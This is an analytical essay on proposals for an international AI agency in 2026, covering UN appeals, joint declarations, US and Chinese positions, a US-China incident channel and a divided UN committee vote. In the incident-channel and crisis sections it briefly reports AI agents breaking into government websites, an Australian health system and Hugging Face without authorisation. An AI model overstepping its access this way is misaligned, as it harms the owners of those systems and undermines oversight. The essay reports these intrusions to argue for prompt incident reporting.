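The UN Secretary-General repeated the appeal to the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that AI was changing security and economies faster than institutions could adapt, and that accountability must extend to the companies that build the systems. He did not ask in either account for an agency that could give those companies orders.

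A year is very short by UN standards, since the scientific panel took 22 months even though it has no power over anyone. A declaration of common principles by November 2027 is realistic. A treaty text by then would fit the schedule above, but governments would have to begin serious talks almost immediately. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure.

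### The risk of acting too early

A treaty written in 2027 would reflect what people understood about AI that year. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, largely because of ChatGPT. If the EU had finished the law in a year, it might have left out the models that now cause the most concern. Such an omission would be much harder to correct in a treaty among rival powers.

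An early agency could also choose the wrong safety tests and then defend them. Companies would learn to pass the tests, governments would assume the agency had dealt with the problem, and a better proposal would have to compete with an established institution. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

Delay also harms people. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medical research and the feared dangers are decades away, an agency that held back useful models in 2029 would lead to deaths without preventing a disaster.

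But these objections apply more to some things an agency might do than to others. Incident reports, shared tests and a register of chips are useful under almost any forecast, and governments can change or abandon them fairly easily. Governments could also use them to find out whether the short forecasts were right. Licences and halt orders do more damage if they are introduced too early, but they also take the longest to negotiate.

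A treaty could therefore start monitoring immediately and keep the stronger powers dormant until a model reached a trigger that members had agreed in advance. The trigger might be completing whole AI research projects without people, or breaking into defended networks in an agreed test. Members would argue hard over the wording, and a state whose company was about to reach the trigger would have a strong incentive to dispute the result. To prevent deadlock, the powers could take effect automatically once independent testers confirmed the result, unless members voted to keep them dormant.

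## Getting governments to agree

Even a treaty that started with monitoring and kept its stronger powers dormant would need governments to sign it. Between September and November 2026, governments issued two joint statements on frontier AI, debated its dangers in the UN Security Council and split over a UN resolution. None of this gave an international body power over any AI developer, but it made clearer which governments want more and what the others object to.

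### The September call for an institution

The September call had 22 signatories when the President of the Republic of Finland published it. Germany, Canada and Australia were among the countries represented, but so were Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the group was more varied than the usual club of rich democracies. The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
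2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The request for an institution is cautious. "Enable verification" could mean anything from recommending methods to sending inspectors, and the institution could convene states but not give them orders. If a model showed in an agreed test that it could break into defended networks, the institution would call a meeting, and each government would then decide for itself whether to restrict the model. That would still be an improvement, because governments would have agreed in advance which kinds of results call for urgent discussion.

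The wording on testing also has a gap, because a test is mandatory only if somebody with legal authority requires it. The signatories could pass laws at home requiring tests, but they addressed this request to companies and did not promise any legislation.

Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, so the signatories' countries received less than a fifth. Those countries can set rules for their own markets but have few frontier developers at home to regulate.

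Not signing the call is weak evidence of opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. France put frontier AI on the Security Council's agenda and later backed a declaration of its own. Other leaders can also still sign the call.

### What the Paris declaration added

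Seven weeks later, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a more detailed text, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All six except France had also backed the September call. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, as did four civil society organisations. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list published that day.

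The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of human control and misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. Even governments that did not sign could use these results to compare models without testing them.

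The signatories' strongest promise is to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. But this is a political declaration, so a company that breaks the promise risks its reputation rather than a fine. The promise is also only as demanding as the national standards behind it. Mistral AI already has to obey the EU's AI Act, while OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, where the federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. The declaration therefore repeats existing duties in Europe and adds little in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

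It could still help prepare for an agency, which would need common tests and comparable results from the start. If companies put unflattering results in the repository, that will be an early sign that the signatories are serious.

### The American objection to global governance

Two days after the September call, foreign ministers and other senior officials discussed frontier AI in the Security Council. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired it, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This argument matters legally because the Council can issue binding orders only after finding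 a threat to peace.

The United States rejected any move in that direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had been blunter in September 2025, when he told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Both statements rule out a binding agency, although the more recent one leaves room for talks.

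President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A global limit would set the United States back more than any other country, because it has the most AI development to slow down. But a limit that also bound China could protect the American lead. Trump's reason is strongest against an agreement that the United States would obey and China could evade. Better verification would weaken it, but wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to foreign authority in principle.

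An American government of either party would also find it hard to accept being outvoted on decisions about its own companies.

At home, the White House has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen's (2026) critical account, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it encourages companies to use internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained that this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

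This is both a practical and a political obstacle for a global agency. Most designs rely on national regulators to carry out the agency's decisions, and the commitment does not create an American one. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not specify its members or powers. An agency that wanted an American model withdrawn would have no obvious federal office to contact.

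American policy may change. Görgen reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before the commitment was signed. A federal law requiring testing and incident reports would probably improve the chances of an international agency more than another joint statement without the United States would.

### China's preference for the United Nations

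China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 calls for AI rules centred on the United Nations and more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). China had launched its own AI cooperation organisation, WAICO, in July.

This position suits China's interests. Mills argues that Beijing is exploiting the absence of 118 countries from the main AI initiatives outside the UN. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so China can win votes there without persuading America's allies. In a forum led by Washington, it would probably have to accept rules that others wrote. Open-source cooperation also gives poorer countries an alternative to American companies and spreads Chinese technology.

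None of these interests requires a body that can give China orders. WAICO has no inspectors, so its creation is little evidence of whether Beijing would admit inspectors to its own data centres. China could also veto binding AI rules in the Security Council. And as long as the United States refuses to negotiate, China gives up almost nothing by supporting UN rules. Other governments could test that support by proposing a specific commitment, such as advance notice of large training runs, and asking China to accept it first.

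China has worked through the UN, but in September it also called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

That dialogue came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of eight, after tariffs and drug enforcement.

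The American and Chinese statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical. The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because a treaty would need one definition. Görgen notes that Trump has asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition to Congress, which could make it harder to find wording that fits both countries' laws.

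The agreement is narrow. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted a Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make relations more durable. For the next round in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development.

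The next round was due in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. The day before it opened, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had asked in September what kind of incident would be serious enough to justify using the channel. It remains unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting settled any of these questions.

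A channel between governments also depends on what companies tell them. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. A warning would reach Beijing in three steps:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. The company tells the US government.
3. The US government uses the channel.

The new channel speeds up only the last step, in which one government warns the other. OpenAI has been slow at the earlier steps of detecting incidents and reporting them. It did not notice when its agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026; according to Görgen, researchers at Transluce discovered it. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health system in June. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.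 With delays like these, Chinese investigators might discover an intrusion before any warning arrived and have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. The channel would be far more useful if both countries required their companies to report such incidents within hours.

### The vote in the General Assembly's committee

On 25 November, the United Nations reported that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is preferable.

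The draft endorses the UN as a forum where governments can talk about civilian AI and development. It also addresses support for the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and includes a provision on respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life. It had little to do with binding authority. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

Opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks began. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Kommersant reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as excuses for delaying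 important decisions.

Mills interprets the vote as a deep split over who should make the rules for AI. The reasons governments gave for their votes suggest that this overstates the division. Norway voted against the draft, even though its prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September call. Canada and Australia had also backed the call. These governments want some kind of international institution, but they did not want Russia's text to shape the discussion. A proposal from a different group of countries might have fared much better.

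Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to create an agency through the General Assembly. If the Assembly used the EU's rule for the number of states that must agree, a proposal would need 107 votes, and this mild text fell 28 short. Some of the missing votes may be fairly easy to win. Zambia, for example, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Funding their delegations would cost very little compared with running an agency.

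The full General Assembly was still due to consider the committee's draft in December. The draft will probably pass there too, since the same 193 states belong to both bodies, but it would be a non-binding recommendation.

### Five routes to an agency

Governments could get from these first steps to an agency in several ways:

| Route | What it needs next | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A universal treaty | A mandate to negotiate that the United States and China both accept | Vague wording that everyone signs, or strict rules that no leading AI state joins |
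| A growing coalition | A draft treaty, a budget and a deadline | More signatures each year but no staff and no shared rules |
| A forum led by the United States | An American law that makes its standards enforceable | A company ignores a standard and keeps selling its model |
| An agreement between the United States and China | A definition of a serious incident and people to answer the calls | Each side learns of the other's incidents from the press |
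| An agreement after a crisis | A treaty text and trained inspectors, ready in advance | Governments respond to a disaster with another declaration |

The routes differ mainly in who has to agree at the beginning. Including more participants makes an agency more representative but also easier to block.

### A universal treaty or a growing coalition

A universal treaty would have the best claim to represent everyone, and the UN has already begun a discussion open to every country. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced several initiatives at the first Global Dialogue in July, including a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build expertise. These could give poorer countries something in return for accepting rules. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of the next Secretary-General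 critical to maintaining momentum.

Broad agreement has come most easily when governments had nothing to lose. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that after a summit in New Delhi, representatives of 86 countries, including the United States and China, supported a joint statement that contained no binding commitments.

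A strict treaty could fail because the states it most needs to bind don't join. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. A ban on unlicensed AI training could win as many votes at the UN without affecting any frontier developer.

A coalition can make a treaty without everyone's consent, as the 1997 landmine treaty showed. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban in October 1996, and 122 states signed it 14 months later, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But a country that bans dangerous AI training at home gets much less protection if a company abroad continues, whereas each country that gave up its landmines made its own land safer whatever the others did.

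An AI coalition would therefore have to use access to its members' markets to influence companies abroad. The 20 countries behind the September call account for roughly a sixth of the world economy. If a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion made sales in each country in proportion to the size of its economy, exclusion from those 20 would cost it a little over €3 billion a year. Including every EU country would raise the coalition's share to about a quarter of the world economy and the developer's loss to about €5 billion. That is enough to make most companies negotiate, but it wouldn't stop one that expects its next model to be worth far more.

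The next step for the September signatories is to move from exploring to negotiating. They could appoint a small team to write a draft, then agree to ban the sale of any frontier model that has not passed an independent test. They could present the draft to larger countries during Britain's G20 presidency. If they are still collecting signatures at the end of 2027 and nobody is working full time on a text, this route will probably not produce an agency before 2030.

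### A forum led by the United States or a pact with China

In the *Financial Times* on 2 July, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall prefer an agency that starts with a coalition. They think Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but criticise him for not mentioning the UN. They also object to treating AI governance mainly as a contest between East and West. In their view, all governments face the same problem of supervising a technology that private companies control.

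A US-led forum would have the great advantage of starting in the country with most of the leading developers, and an American president would accept it more easily than a UN body. However, a forum can't make companies comply unless a government gives its standards legal force, and the White House has so far preferred a moral commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Görgen. Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government.

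An American industry group could write good technical standards quickly, and a later agency could adopt them. But its members would be judging their own products, and they could weaken a standard that became expensive to meet. China would be unlikely to accept its rules, and countries that had no say in writing them might prefer to join WAICO.

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and would cover the great majority of the world's AI compute. It would also directly address each government's fear of slowing down alone. The incident channel resembles an early step on the path MIRI described for reaching an agreement gradually. Bessent has said that the need to manage new areas of risk will grow as the technology advances, so his government has not ruled out going further.

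The later steps would be harder. The two presidents could agree on a hotline themselves, but a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US senators voting. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them more easily, as happened with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A quarrel over tariffs could also easily interrupt talks on AI, since the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at the September summit.

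Other countries would also have reason to worry about a pact in which they had no vote, because the two powers might agree to limit everyone else's AI more strictly than their own. A coalition of these countries could reduce this risk by preparing its own proposals and offering something both powers need, such as chip-making equipment from the Netherlands or neutral inspectors from Singapore.

### Waiting for a crisis

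Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The nuclear accident convention that followed Chernobyl and the EU's common banking supervision are good precedents for this.

The summer of 2026 was a small test of this idea. AI agents broke into Hugging Face and several government systems, and within about four months governments had held a Security Council meeting, agreed on an incident channel and signed two joint statements. That is fast for diplomacy, but the incidents did limited damage and the commitments were limited too. The incidents also led the White House to endorse self-regulation, which shows that a shock can push governments in different directions.

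A much larger incident would put more pressure on governments to act, but not necessarily to create an international agency. If an American model shut down hospitals in China, the Chinese government might suspect an attack and refuse to talk. Governments could also take over their own AI companies and develop AI faster to avoid depending on a rival's promises.

Governments would therefore do better to prepare for a crisis than to wait for one. Negotiators with only weeks to reach a deal tend to use existing texts and institutions, as governments used the IAEA after Chernobyl. The governments behind the September call don't need permission from the United States or China to prepare. They could fund a small secretariat now, have it draft a treaty and train inspectors, and test the arrangements in exercises with volunteer companies.
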